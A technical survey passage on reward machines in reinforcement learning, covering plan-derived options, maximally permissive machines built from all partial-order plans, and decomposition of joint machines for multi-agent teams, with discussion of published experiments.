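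Each planning action a supplies one option, which stops in the environment states where the agent perceives α(a). Actions with the same observation share an option, so delivering coffee and delivering mail both become "go to the office". If option o runs for k steps from state s to state s′ and collects rewards r₁, …, rₖ, the meta-controller moves its estimate q(s, o) towards

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max q(s′, o′),

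where the maximum is over the options it could pick next.

The reward machine then narrows the meta-controller's choice. If Pₒ is the label at which option o stops, the options available in machine state u are

Ω(u) = {o | δᵤ(u, Pₒ) ≠ u},

that is, only those that would change the machine's state. The bridge domain has five options, one for each material and workshop. An unrestricted meta-controller can string three of them together in 125 ways, and only two of those complete the partial-order plan for an iron bridge (assuming that no option crosses another marked cell on its way). With the restriction, only those two are left. The meta-controller has to learn just one thing, whether to fetch wood or iron first from where it stands. Under the chain it has nothing to learn, since every state allows a single option.

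Toro Icarte and colleagues build options from the machine, one for each pair of connected machine states. Their coffee-and-mail machine yields nine options. Four of these keep the machine in the same state, and they left out options of that kind in their experiments. "Get coffee before the mail" and "get coffee after the mail" are separate options. Each option earns a bonus for moving the machine to its target state and a penalty for moving it to any other. The agent learns from the penalty to avoid triggering the wrong event on the way, which it does not learn from an option that only aims for a place. The drawback is that these options are specific to one machine, whereas "go to the office" is useful for any task that involves the office.

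Both kinds of option aim to reach their own subgoal quickly, even when this makes the whole task longer. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a robot that walks to the nearest coffee machine even when another one is closer to the office. The same problem occurs in the bridge task if the agent already has iron and stands in cell 4 of a longer corridor, with wood in cells 2 and 7 and the factory in cell 10. The wood option goes to cell 2, so the agent needs ten steps in all, while going through cell 7 would take six. The meta-controller can't correct this because it has only one option for wood.

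One remedy is to let later rewards influence earlier options. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a planner to string options together, but it trains each option on returns that continue after the option stops. An agent collecting iron then learns not to rush to the ore if it would arrive weak and next to an enemy. The system collected a diamond in 88.2% of attempts in Craftax-Classic, a survival game similar to Minecraft, 1.9 times the rate of the best alternative. That figure reflects the whole system, including action descriptions that a language model wrote and then corrected during training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the longer returns.

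### The 2019 experiments

Illanes and colleagues compared four methods. One followed a sequential plan strictly, and one used a partial-order plan with the restricted meta-controller. The other two used the same two reward machines but let the meta-controller pick any option. A standard planner, Fast Downward, found the sequential plans, and an optimisation program then removed unnecessary ordering constraints. All four started with options already trained on small tasks and were tested on new tasks.

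The office world had seven goals with ten starting positions each, and the researchers ran every combination ten times. The Minecraft-style world had ten maps, ten goals and three starting positions for each map-goal pair, and they ran every combination three times. The table shows how many more steps each method's solutions took than the best solutions any method found.

| World | Training steps | Partial-order, restricted | Sequential, followed strictly | Unrestricted |
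|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 10,000 | about 3 | about 6 | over 12 |
| Minecraft-style | 100,000 | about 3 | about 12 | at least 35 |

Training is measured in episodes in the paper's text, but in steps in its graphs and in the earlier version of the paper. With the partial-order reward but no restriction, the meta-controller needed over 30,000 steps in the office world and almost 500,000 in the Minecraft-style world to match the restricted one. Since both methods had the same reward and options, the difference comes from ruling out useless choices. The gap between the first two columns of results comes from the freedom to reorder actions.

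In a third, continuous world, the agent controlled its acceleration on a map full of moving animals and had to collect resources from them. The restricted partial-order method found a shorter solution than its unrestricted counterpart in 6,936 of 8,000 cases, or 86.7%. Its solutions were still poor after a million training steps, averaging over 30 steps longer than optimal.

Varricchione and colleagues rebuilt both kinds of machine in 2024 and trained agents on them without options, so the agents learned every grid move directly. They used three CraftWorld tasks, ten maps per task and 10 million training steps per agent. The partial-order machines again led to higher rewards than the chains in all three tasks, which suggests that the benefit of a looser order doesn't depend on using options.

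### The 2020 system and the Office World comparison

In their 2020 paper, Illanes and colleagues dropped the reward machine and used the plan to guide the meta-controller directly. Before each choice, the program finds which actions the plan allows next, and the meta-controller picks among their options. When the chosen option stops, the program marks its action as done. The subset machine tracks completed actions in the same way, but here the plan no longer provides any reward. Instead, the environment gives a reward of −1 for an ordinary move and −10 for walking into a wall or onto a decoration. The environment state now includes what the robot is carrying and has delivered, so this reward needs no extra memory.

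Guiding the agent by the plan also removes the need for a separate office label for each of two deliveries, which the 2019 machines require. If a robot arrives with coffee and mail, the option for the coffee delivery stops at the office. The option for the mail delivery then stops immediately, because the robot is already there.

The experiment gave each agent four tasks in a row, roughly from easy to hard, with 5 million training steps for each. Between tasks the meta-controller started afresh, but the options kept what they had learned. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers paused training and tested the current policy from ten fixed starting positions in the office world. These are the results for the last office task:

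| Method | Training steps in this task | Distance from optimal |
|---|---|---|
| partial-order plan | 70,000 | about 10 steps |
| standard hierarchical learning | at least 1.8 million | comparable |
| Q-learning | 3.85 million | optimal |

The partial-order method reached similar quality about 26 times as fast as standard hierarchical learning. Standard hierarchical learning later came within about five steps of optimal, though its performance never stabilised, and only Q-learning found optimal behaviour. A plan can exclude the best policy along with the bad ones, so more training does not necessarily lead to optimal behaviour.

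The figure of 70,000 also excludes the 15 million steps for which the options had already trained on the three earlier tasks. Standard hierarchical learning had the same head start, so the comparison with it is fair. Q-learning had no options to carry over, so the plan-guided agent can't be expected to finish 55 times sooner when there is only one task to solve. The result supports the narrower claim that a plan lets an agent learn a new task quickly once it has learned the skills the plan calls for. Even this did not hold in the Minecraft-style world, where an agent could undo its own work by walking across a workshop. There, the partial-order method did no better than standard hierarchical learning.

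A follow-up, *RePReL*, shows that the options could have been trained faster. Kokel, Manoharan and colleagues gave each planning action a reduced view of the environment containing only what matters for that action. The view for fetching mail, for instance, leaves out whether the robot has delivered coffee. They trained both their own system and the sequential version of the 2020 system from scratch in the office world. On the mail delivery task, their agent reached the optimum in under 10,000 steps, while the 2020 system had not reached it after 30,000. On the other three tasks, their agent needed under 15,000 steps.

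### Machine states taken from the planner

The chain of Illanes and colleagues numbers the stages of a plan. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-independent reward machines for modular integration of planning and learning*, use the planning states that the plan passes through. One set of sensors reports the planner's facts, such as has-wood. The planner reads them once to find the initial planning state I and computes a sequential plan from there. The machine starts in I, and during training it reads the same sensors to follow the agent's progress. For the iron bridge it looks like this:

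| Index | Planning state | Condition for entering it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | start |
| 1 | {has-wood} | φ₁ |
| 2 | {has-wood, has-iron} | φ₂ |
| 3 | {has-bridge} | φ₃, with a positive reward |

The machine starts in the planner's initial state, so it avoids the problem that a fixed start causes when the agent already has wood.

Each φ is a logical formula over the facts. De Giacomo and colleagues describe it as denoting the planning states the agent can reach by executing the plan up to that point. If φ₁ means "wood and nothing else" and the agent picks up iron first, the machine stays at index 0 even as the agent builds the bridge. This is because the agent's planning states are {has-iron}, {has-wood, has-iron} and {has-bridge}, none of which is {has-wood}.

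A looser φ₁ that requires only has-wood works better, because the machine can then register the iron one step after the wood, unless the agent uses the factory on that step. Suitable formulas come from working backwards through the plan to find what the remaining actions require. The agent needs wood and iron before use-factory, but only wood before get-iron. The 2020 system of Illanes and colleagues included an optional monitor that computed these conditions to detect when the agent could skip part of a plan or had to repeat it.

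### What the learner sees, and what still connects it to the planner

When the machine changes state, it sends the learner a signal σ = ⟨index, reward⟩. The learner combines the index, which is just a number, with its own observations and treats the combination as its state, as in the product process. If the environment also gives rewards, the machine's rewards must be much larger, or the agent may collect the environment's instead and ignore the plan.

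De Giacomo and colleagues call such a machine *domain-independent* because its signals use neither the planner's facts nor the learner's observations. A programmer can replace the planner without changing the learner, or attach the same machine to a different robot. The programmer also doesn't have to write a function that translates the learner's state into the planner's facts, which may be impossible if the learner can't observe what those facts describe.

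The idea comes from *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), named after a *Star Wars* device that limits what a droid can do. In the paper's example, an authority wants a robot at a party to serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors. The robot doesn't observe guests' ages or what each has received, but a separate monitor does and signals to the robot how far the rule has progressed and when the robot has earned a reward.

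The two sets of observations are still related, because both depend on the state of the world. De Giacomo and colleagues describe this with features, which are functions of that state. The learner sees some features and the monitor sees others. In the bridge task, a robot that knows only its coordinates can learn that walking to a certain cell changes the index from 0 to 1, because the wood is always there. If the wood moved between episodes, the robot could not tell from the index where it had gone and would have to search. The 2021 paper adds that the two sets of sensors may need a common clock so that the signal arrives with the right observation.

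This differs less from ordinary reward machines than the name suggests. Q-learning on the product process also needs only the environment state, the machine state and the reward. The planner's sensors amount to a labelling function, which the machine can use but the learner can't. This separation makes the parts easier to recombine but slows learning somewhat. A learner that receives only the current index and reward can't use CRM, for example, because CRM has to run each label through every machine state.

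To make up some of that speed, De Giacomo and colleagues treat each transition of the machine as a subtask and control exploration separately for each. At the start of a subtask, the learner computes its past success rate p and, with probability p, follows its best known policy without random moves until the next signal. A subtask that succeeds 90% of the time is therefore explored on only one attempt in ten. In slides of the same title, De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues describe another way to reduce learning. A taxi may have to collect a passenger from either of two places and always drive to the same destination. The two plans meet in a common planning state, which two chains with numbered stages would not reveal, and the agent has nothing new to learn from there.

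The 2021 experiments combined machines and learners in six ways:

- In the game Breakout, one learner trained with two machines, which asked it to break four columns of bricks from left to right or from right to left. It saw the paddle and the ball but not the bricks.
- In Sapientino, where a robot visits coloured cells in a fixed order, one machine served two robots. One could move in four directions, and the other could only drive forwards or backwards and turn.
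- In a Minecraft-style task with ten subgoals, another single machine served the same two kinds of robot.

All six learners reached the planner's goal, and all six learned faster with separate exploration for each subtask. Building each combination from scratch would have taken six machines and six learners, but the researchers needed four machines and three learners. The experiments show that the parts can be recombined. The researchers did not compare their method with one that uses an explicit mapping, so they did not measure how much the separation slows learning.

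## How can one machine cover every way of doing a task?

A machine built from one plan rewards only that plan's way of reaching the goal, so even the partial-order machine for an iron bridge gives no reward for building a rope bridge. In 2024, Varricchione and colleagues introduced the *maximally permissive reward machine*, which is built by finding all the partial-order plans for a task and combining them into a single machine. The agent can then choose which bridge to build as well as the order of the steps.

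### Searching for all the plans

This search continues until no alternatives remain, whereas an ordinary partial-order planner stops at the first plan it finds. The search works backwards from the goal, starting with a plan that has only two dummy steps, *start* and *finish*. The start step has no preconditions, and its effects are the facts of the initial planning state. The finish step has no effects, and its preconditions are the goal.

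A precondition is *open* until the search chooses a step that supplies it. The search records that choice as a *causal link* (a′, p, a), which means that step a′ makes fact p true for step a, so a′ has to come before a. For the bridge task, the search proceeds as follows:

1. The only open precondition is has-bridge, which the finish step needs. Two actions supply it, so the search splits into a factory branch and a toolshed branch.
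2. In the factory branch, the search adds use-factory, which has two open preconditions of its own, has-wood and has-iron.
3. Only get-wood supplies has-wood and only get-iron supplies has-iron, so the search adds both and links them to use-factory.
4. Nothing is open any more. The search removes the two dummy steps, stores the iron-bridge plan, and goes back to the toolshed branch, where it finds the rope-bridge plan in the same way.

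No link connects get-wood and get-iron, so their order stays free.

A step *threatens* a link (a′, p, a) if it makes p false, and it must then come either before a′ or after a. The bridge task has no threats, but they would appear if the agent also had to make a stick. A workbench in CraftWorld turns wood into a stick and uses up the wood, just as the factory does. If the search tries to supply both workshops with a single get-wood, each workshop threatens the other's wood and would have to come after the other. This is impossible, so the search abandons the attempt. With two occurrences of get-wood, it finds two consistent orders. The agent can make the stick before fetching the wood for the bridge, or build the bridge before fetching the wood for the stick. Each order becomes a separate partial-order plan.

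Repeated actions can keep the search from ever finishing. If a robot can walk from one room to another and back, there are infinitely many plans, each with one more round trip than the last. Read literally, the 2024 paper's definition of the set of all plans allows each action only once per plan. That keeps the set finite, but then the task of making a stick and a bridge has no plan. A program that allows repetition therefore needs a limit on plan length. Even without repetition, the number of plans can be exponential in the number of actions. Varricchione and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice because an abstract domain usually has few actions.

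### From plans to a machine

Each linearisation of each plan takes the agent through a series of planning states. The maximally permissive machine uses these series, or *histories*, as its own states. It has one state for every history that the agent can have partway through a linearisation, plus a single state u_g for success. The remaining parts are these:

- The initial state is the history that contains only the initial planning state, which is [∅] for the bridge task.
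- The alphabet is the set of postconditions of the actions in the plans, which gives the five labels listed earlier for the bridge task.
- On reading label P in history u, the machine computes S = (last(u) \ P⁻) ∪ P⁺, where last(u) is the last planning state in u. If S satisfies the goal, the machine moves to u_g. If u followed by S is also one of its histories, it moves there. Otherwise it stays in u.
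- The reward is 0 for reaching u_g and −1 for every other step.

The four sequential plans for a bridge give eight unfinished histories, so the machine has nine states. In the table, "wood" is short for has-wood, and the last column lists the labels that occur next in some plan.

| State | History | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ | ∅ | u₁ on wood, u₂ on iron, u₃ on grass |
| u₁ | ∅, {wood} | u₄ on iron, u₆ on grass |
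| u₂ | ∅, {iron} | u₅ on wood |
| u₃ | ∅, {grass} | u₇ on wood |
| u₄ | ∅, {wood}, {wood, iron} | u_g on factory |
| u₅ | ∅, {iron}, {wood, iron} | u_g on factory |
| u₆ | ∅, {wood}, {wood, grass} | u_g on toolshed |
| u₇ | ∅, {grass}, {wood, grass} | u_g on toolshed |

An agent that picks up wood first has not yet committed to either bridge. It can choose whichever second material gives the shorter route from its current position.

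The reward of −1 applies to every step in the environment, including steps that don't change the machine's state. With γ = 1, an episode that succeeds after n steps has a return of −(n − 1), so the best policy takes the fewest steps. The single-plan machines of Illanes and colleagues give a reward of 1 only at the end. With γ = 1, routes of 60 and 600 steps would have the same return, so those machines need a discount factor below 1 to favour short routes.

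Under the goal rule, any label that contains has-bridge⁺ sends the machine to u_g from every other state, even from u₀, because it puts has-bridge into the computed planning state. The machine therefore gives exactly the same rewards as a machine with only two states, "no bridge yet" and "bridge built". Picking up wood gives a reward of −1, like any other step. The extra states provide information, so a policy that sees the machine state can head for the factory when the agent has wood and iron, and for the wood when it has only iron.

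### Histories or planning states?

If the extra states are meant to inform the learner, some are redundant. In both u₄ and u₅, the agent has wood and iron and needs a factory. The states differ only in which material the agent picked up first, and that no longer matters.

Merging histories that end in the same planning state is safe in general. The next planning state depends only on last(u) and the label, and the reward depends only on whether the machine reaches the goal. The transition rule also requires the extended history to belong to some plan, which depends on earlier steps. But a sequence of actions that leads from {wood, iron} to the goal works however the agent obtained the wood and iron. Because the search leaves out plans with wasted steps, it may list a continuation after one history and omit it after another, in which case merging adds a working route without removing any.

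Each state of the merged machine is a planning state, and each transition corresponds to a planning action that leads from one planning state to another. For the bridge task, the machine has seven states: ∅, {wood}, {iron}, {grass}, {wood, iron}, {wood, grass} and the goal.

The difference is only two states here, but it grows quickly with the number of materials. Suppose a task needs n materials, which the agent can gather in any order, and then one crafting step. Each ordered selection of materials is a different history, but all orderings of the same subset lead to the same planning state.

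| Materials | Histories before crafting | Planning states before crafting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 |
| 5 | 326 | 32 |
| 10 | 9,864,101 | 1,024 |

For five materials, there are 1 + 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 histories, where each term counts the ordered selections of a given length.

The number of planning states still doubles with each added material. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) addresses this growth. It attaches an agenda of unfinished subtasks to each machine state and gives each subtask on the agenda its own *coupled* states. The paper's Q-learning algorithm uses these coupled states to break the task into parts. In tests on four domains, the algorithm scaled better than the baselines on long tasks with unordered subtasks.

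Extra histories also make training take longer. In the gold task, for example, the agent has to build a bridge and then walk to the gold. The history machine has four different states for an agent with a bridge, one for each way of building it, and plain Q-learning has to learn the same walk separately in each. CRM can update all four from a single experience, but it then makes four updates instead of the one required with the merged machine.

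### Detours that no plan contains

The search finds only plans without wasted steps, but an agent can take a wasted step by accident. Suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of a corridor and picks up whatever it walks over. Cell 2 contains iron, cell 3 grass, cell 4 wood and cell 5 a toolshed. Walking four steps to the right produces a rope bridge. The table shows how three machines behave along this route. The history machine here is a program that stores only the transitions that occur in plans, without the rule that any goal state ends the task.

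| Cell | History machine | Machine for the rope plan alone | All planning states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ∅, {iron} | nothing done | {iron} |
| 3 | no change | get-grass done | {iron, grass} |
| 4 | ∅, {iron}, {wood, iron} | get-grass and get-wood done | {wood, iron, grass} |
| 5 | no change, no success | success | success |

The history machine recorded the iron as the first step towards an iron bridge. It had no state for an agent with both iron and grass, so it never registered the grass. The single-plan machine ignored the iron and succeeded. Under this stricter reading, adding plans to a machine can make it less permissive. The goal rule in the published construction corrects the outcome, because the bridge counts regardless of what the machine has recorded. But the machine's state after cell 4 still omits the grass, so the learner has incomplete information about what the agent is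 carrying.

The machine in the last column avoids both problems by keeping every planning state the agent can reach, whether or not it lies on a plan. For the bridge task, these are the eight subsets of the three materials plus the goal. That makes nine states, as many as in the history machine. Larger domains need more states, as the counts for the three tasks in the 2024 experiments show. Each count includes one state for success.

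| Task | Sequential plans | Histories | Planning states on a plan | All reachable planning states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | 4 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| gold | 4 | 13 | 8 | 17 |
| gold or gem | 7 | 20 | 11 | 65 |

A program can store the current planning state and update it from each label, instead of listing all 65 states in advance. Only the planning states the agent visits then take up memory.

### A machine built from abstract states

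A group at Google had already used abstract states as machine states in 2020. Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines*, built their machines from demonstrations instead of a planning domain. Hand-written detectors report facts such as "the red block is in the gripper". Each demonstration then becomes a sequence of sets of facts. These sets are the nodes of a graph, and an edge joins two nodes if one follows the other in some demonstration. The machine starts in L(s₀) and always moves to the state that matches the current label:

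δᵤ(u, σ) = σ.

Such a machine adds no memory because its state is just the label of the current environment state. It therefore suits only tasks in which the current facts determine whether the agent has succeeded. Camacho and colleagues gave the machine state to the learner as an extra input and used the graph to compute a denser reward. This reward has the same form as the adjustment in C-PREP, γV(u′) − V(u), but here V(u) is γ^dist(u), where dist(u) is the number of edges on the shortest path from u to the goal.

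The experiments used a simulated robot arm that saw its workspace in colour images from above. In one task, it had to stack one red block on another. The arm should pick up a block when two are on the table and place the held block when only one is. *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, a later version of the work, compares the learned values with the true optimal ones for γ = 0.7. Both learners in the table received the denser reward.

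| Situation | Action | Optimal | With machine state | Without machine state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two blocks on the table | pick | 0 | −0.021 | −0.073 |
| two blocks on the table | place | −0.147 | −0.152 | −0.090 |
| one on the table, one held | pick | −0.21 | −0.355 | −0.150 |
| one on the table, one held | place | 0 | −0.061 | −0.112 |

Without the machine state, the right and wrong actions had nearly the same value. The images contained enough information to tell the two situations apart, and the same kind of network easily learned to do so when the researchers trained it on that problem alone. In a longer task with three coloured blocks and six steps, the machine state alone didn't help. With the denser reward alone, the learner needed 1,500 training steps to reach an acceptable success rate, but with both it needed only 200. The result supports the idea that machine states can help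 a learner even when they carry no memory and do not change which policy is best.

A graph built from demonstrations contains only the abstract states and transitions that appear in them. In the three-block task, Camacho and colleagues always placed the red block first, then green, then blue. That order passes through seven abstract states, while allowing every order, with each block going only to its proper place, gives 20. The other 13 have no distance to the goal unless some demonstration includes them. A planning domain would supply all 20. Camacho and colleagues nevertheless found that the fixed order gave slightly better performance than demonstrations in arbitrary order, and they suspect that it steered the robot's exploration in a useful direction.

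### A different kind of planning graph

The "abstract planning graph" of Camacho and colleagues differs from the *planning graph* built by Graphplan, a planner that Avrim Blum and Merrick Furst introduced in 1995. Graphplan's graph alternates between layers of facts and layers of actions. For the bridge task, the first layer of facts is empty. The next layer contains the three actions the agent can perform with nothing in hand, and the layer after that contains the facts they make possible, which are has-wood, has-iron and has-grass. The next two layers contain all five actions and all four facts. Graphplan also marks pairs of facts that cannot both be true at the same layer. In the last layer, has-wood and has-bridge form such a pair because both workshops use up the wood.

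A node in Graphplan's graph is one fact or one action at one time step, whereas a node in the planning-state graph is a complete set of facts. Representing facts separately keeps Graphplan's graph small even for domains with millions of planning states, but it makes the graph unsuitable as a reward machine. A reward machine is an automaton, so it is in one state at a time, but an agent with wood and iron corresponds to two nodes in the same layer. A whole layer doesn't describe a situation the agent can be in either, because it lists every fact that *might* be true by that time step.

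### The 2024 experiments

Varricchione and colleagues tested their machine on three CraftWorld tasks: building a bridge, getting gold, and getting either gold or a gem. To get the gem, the agent needs an axe, which it makes at the toolshed from iron and a stick. The gem option adds a third partial-order plan and three more sequential plans.

The researchers used ten maps for each task. On each map, they trained one agent with the maximally permissive machine, one for each partial-order plan and one for each sequential plan, for a total of 250 agents. The agents used Q-learning with γ = 1, in episodes of at most 1,000 steps. After every 10,000 steps, the researchers tested each agent from five fixed starting positions on the same map.

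In all three tasks, agents with the maximally permissive machine ended with higher rewards than agents with single-plan machines, as the paper's optimality theorems predict. They also took longer to converge in all three, most clearly in the gold-or-gem task.

Two choices in the experimental design favoured the maximally permissive machine. The researchers made the maps so that the quickest plan depends on where the agent starts. On the first bridge map, for instance, an iron bridge is quicker from the upper half and a rope bridge from the lower half, so no single plan can do well from everywhere. The published graphs also pool the results of all agents with the same kind of single-plan machine, so plans that suit a map badly lower the combined result. The comparison therefore shows the permissive machine's advantage over a plan chosen without regard to the map, but not its advantage over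 the best single plan for each map, which would be a harder test.

One example from the gold-or-gem task allows a direct comparison. All four agents started from the same position on the same map.

| Machine | Result |
|---|---|
| all plans | gem, 60 steps |
| gem plan | gem, 60 steps |
| gold plan with rope bridge | gold, 63 steps |
| gold plan with iron bridge | not completed after 10 million training steps |

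The agent with all plans did exactly as well as the agent with the right plan, and nobody had to know in advance which plan that was. Choosing the rope bridge would have taken only three more steps, 63 instead of 60, but choosing the iron bridge would have meant failing the task. That failure is a better argument for the maximally permissive machine than the three-step difference. However, it is a single case, and it is unclear whether the iron was too far away or training failed for some other reason.

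In a short summary of the work, Varricchione and colleagues suggest that convergence is slower because an agent with more ways to do a task has more to explore. Camacho and colleagues found a slight benefit from a fixed order of demonstrations, which is consistent with this explanation. The histories may also account for some of the delay. The gold-or-gem task had the most noticeable slowdown, and its machine has 20 states when 11 would be enough. Training the same agents on the merged machine would separate the two explanations, because merging removes the duplicate states but keeps all the agent's choices.

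### Using only some of the plans

When a task has too many plans to include them all, Varricchione and colleagues propose using a *top-k* planner, which returns only the k best, and building the machine from a varied selection of those. This could make training faster but reduce quality somewhat.

The plans need to be varied because planners usually rank plans by number of actions or total cost, and neither necessarily matches the distance the agent walks. In the gold-or-gem task, the four sequential plans for gold have four actions each, and the three for the gem have five. A planner asked for the four shortest plans would leave out the gem, although it was the quickest goal in the example above. In the bridge task, all four plans have three actions, so a planner asked for two might return two plans that build an iron bridge in different orders and none that build a rope bridge.

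*Learning from Less* (2025) handles alternative plans without a reward machine. Its planning component, Dylan, assigns a probability to every candidate plan. The agent receives an extra reward computed from all of these probabilities using log-sum-exp, a smooth approximation of the maximum, so no plan is ruled out but likelier plans count for more. A scaling factor keeps the extra reward from outweighing the task reward.

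*Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (2025) still generates reward machines from symbolic plans, but in a domain the agent has partly learned. Some of the learned actions may not work in the environment. The system therefore changes the costs of the actions in the plan it used, so that it can switch to another plan and avoid training on a machine that leads to a dead end. An agent stuck with the iron-bridge plan in the example above would benefit from switching, but only after spending time on the plan that failed.

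Steps with no fixed order in a partial-order plan can also happen at the same time. In *Concurrent Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines*, Trapasso and Jonsson (2025) therefore divide the plan among several agents and give each agent its own reward machine.

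## How are machines built for a team of agents?

A team task is hard to learn with a single learner that controls every agent, because the learner needs a value for each combination of positions and joint actions. *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives a figure of about two billion values for three agents on a 10 by 10 grid. If each agent learns separately instead, its environment keeps changing because its teammates change their behaviour as they learn.

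Neary and colleagues avoid both problems with two kinds of reward machine. A joint machine defines when the team has succeeded. Each agent also has an individual machine that covers only its own part of the task, so the agent can train without teammates present.

### Splitting a joint machine

Their main example is the three-button task, which Varricchione and colleagues later reused. Agent 1 presses the yellow button to let agent 2 through, and agent 2 presses the green button to let agent 3 through. Agents 2 and 3 then stand on the red button together, which opens agent 1's way to the goal.

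Neary and colleagues wrote the joint machine by hand. It reads single events instead of sets of facts and has eight states:

| State | Situation | What moves the machine on |
|---|---|---|
| u_I | nothing pressed | yellow button |
| u₁ | yellow pressed | green button |
| u₂ | green pressed | agent 2 or 3 steps onto the red button |
| u₃, u₄ | one of the two is on the red button | the other joins |
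| u₅ | both are on the red button | red button |
| u₆ | red pressed | agent 1 reaches the goal, reward 1 |
| u₇ | task complete | – |

The machine also moves back from u₃, u₄ and u₅ when an agent steps off the red button.

To split the machine, the designer gives each agent i a set Σᵢ of events that it can observe. Agent 1 observes the yellow button, the red button and the goal. The *projection* of the joint machine onto Σᵢ then merges states by two rules:

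- If an event outside Σᵢ leads from u to u′, merge u and u′.
- If two merged states both have a transition for the same event in Σᵢ, merge the states those transitions lead to.

Agent 1 can't observe the green button or who is standing on the red one, so u₁ to u₅ become one state in its machine. The machine has four states: press yellow, wait for red, go to the goal, and done. On a 10 by 10 grid with five actions, agent 1 has at most 100 × 5 × 3 = 1,500 values to learn.

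Agent 2 can't observe the goal, so u₆ and u₇ merge in its machine. A merged state counts as final if it contains a final state of the joint machine. Agent 2 therefore receives its reward when the red button goes down, before agent 1 reaches the goal. The same is true of agent 3.

Each agent then trains alone with Q-learning on its own machine. Some events, such as the red button for agent 1, need a teammate, and the training program simulates these at random. In the experiments, when an agent was where a shared event could occur, the program triggered the event with probability 0.3 at each step. Agent 1 therefore waits about three steps on average for the red button during training, far less than it would in the real team. When the agents act together, they must confirm shared events with one another before their machines change state, and this is the only communication they need.

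In the original experiments, agents using projected machines learned a two-agent meeting task more than ten times as fast as a central learner, though a hierarchical method did slightly better. With ten agents, those using projected machines learned the task in the time allowed, but those using the hierarchical method or independent Q-learning did not. In the button task, the team trained with projected machines finished 20 steps sooner than the team trained with the hierarchical method.

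### When do the parts add up to the whole?

Projection always produces a machine for each agent, but those machines may not describe the team task. For example, if agent 1 couldn't observe the yellow button, its machine would not include a step for pressing that button.

Neary and colleagues require the *parallel composition* of the individual machines to be *bisimilar* to the joint machine. The parallel composition runs the individual machines side by side and succeeds when all of them have succeeded. It is bisimilar to the joint machine if each can match every transition and reward of the other. In that case, a sequence of events completes the team task exactly when each agent's view of that sequence completes that agent's machine. A program can check this condition before training starts. If the check fails, the designer can let agents observe more events and try again.

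Corazza, Partovi Aria and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information*, give an example that fails the check. Agent 1 has to close a leaking pipe and unlock a door, in either order. Agent 2 waits for the door and then starts a generator. If the generator starts while the pipe is still leaking, the team has failed. Agent 2 can't observe the pipe, and agent 1 can't observe the generator. Suppose the events occur in the order door, generator, pipe:

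| Event | Agent 1's machine | Agent 2's machine | Joint machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| door | pipe still to do | generator to do | unsafe to start generator |
| generator | no change | reward 1 | failure |
| pipe | reward 1 | no change | failure |

Both agents receive their full reward for a flooded generator.

But that order can't occur in this environment, because a one-way ramp keeps agent 1 from returning to the pipe after it has unlocked the door. Corazza and colleagues express this fact in temporal logic, translate it into an automaton C, and combine C with both the joint machine and the parallel composition before comparing them. The generator task passes this weaker check, and the guarantee still holds for every sequence of events that can occur in the environment. The program also uses this fact to speed up training by ending an episode as soon as agent 1 unlocks the door too early.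 Over 50 runs, separate training converged in about a tenth as many steps as central training. The method depends on an expert who knows about the ramp and describes it correctly.

When the condition holds and the agents confirm shared events, the team's success probability V has bounds in terms of the individual probabilities V₁, …, Vₙ:

max(0, V₁ + … + Vₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ V ≤ min(V₁, …, Vₙ).

If three agents each succeed with probability 0.95, the team succeeds with probability between 0.85 and 0.95. With ten such agents the lower bound is 0.5, and with 25 it is 0, which is uninformative. Neary and colleagues define each Vᵢ for an agent acting within the team, so a success rate measured in solo training, with simulated teammates, can't be used directly in the formula.

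### From a game model to a strategy

Neary and colleagues start from a given joint machine. Varricchione and colleagues (2026) compute both the joint machine and the individual machines from an abstract model of the environment and a formula for the task.

The abstract model is an *epistemic concurrent game structure*. It resembles a planning domain, except that all agents choose actions at the same time and the model specifies which states each agent can tell apart. The button task needs only five abstract states. In the table, Y, G and R stand for the pressed buttons, and the middle columns show what each agent observes.

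| Abstract state | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | 1 presses yellow |
| {Y} | {Y} | {Y} | ∅ | 2 presses green |
| {Y, G} | {Y} | {Y, G} | {G} | 2 and 3 press red |
| {Y, G, R} | {Y, R} | {Y, G, R} | {G, R} | 1 goes to the goal |
| {Y, G, R, Goal} | {Y, R, Goal} | {Y, G, R} | {G, R} | – |

Two states are indistinguishable to an agent if its column has the same entry in both rows.

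The task is a formula in a small fragment of *alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL), a logic for stating what a group of agents can bring about. The fragment allows three kinds of statement about the whole team, Agt:

- ⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩ ○B: the team can ensure that B is true at the next step.
- ⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩ □A: the team can ensure that A stays true forever.
- ⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩ A U B: the team can ensure A until B.

"The team can ensure A until B" means that the agents have a strategy that eventually makes B true and keeps A true at every step before that. For example, the task of a robot that must deliver coffee without breaking anything is "nothing broken until coffee delivered". The button task has no condition to maintain, so its formula is ⟨⟨Agt⟩⟩ ⊤ U Goal, where ⊤ is always true.

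The strategy must be *uniform*, meaning that an agent chooses the same action in any two states it can't tell apart. Agent 3 can't tell ∅ from {Y}, so it couldn't follow a strategy that required it to act differently in them. The strategy must also succeed from every state that looks the same as the starting state. For Varricchione and colleagues, these are the states that the agents can't distinguish from it even by pooling their observations. In *MARL with Reward Machines*, a later lecture in their series, Alechina and Logan require the strategy to succeed from every state that at least one agent considers possible. The button strategy meets this stricter requirement too, because agent 2 presses green if someone has already pressed yellow.

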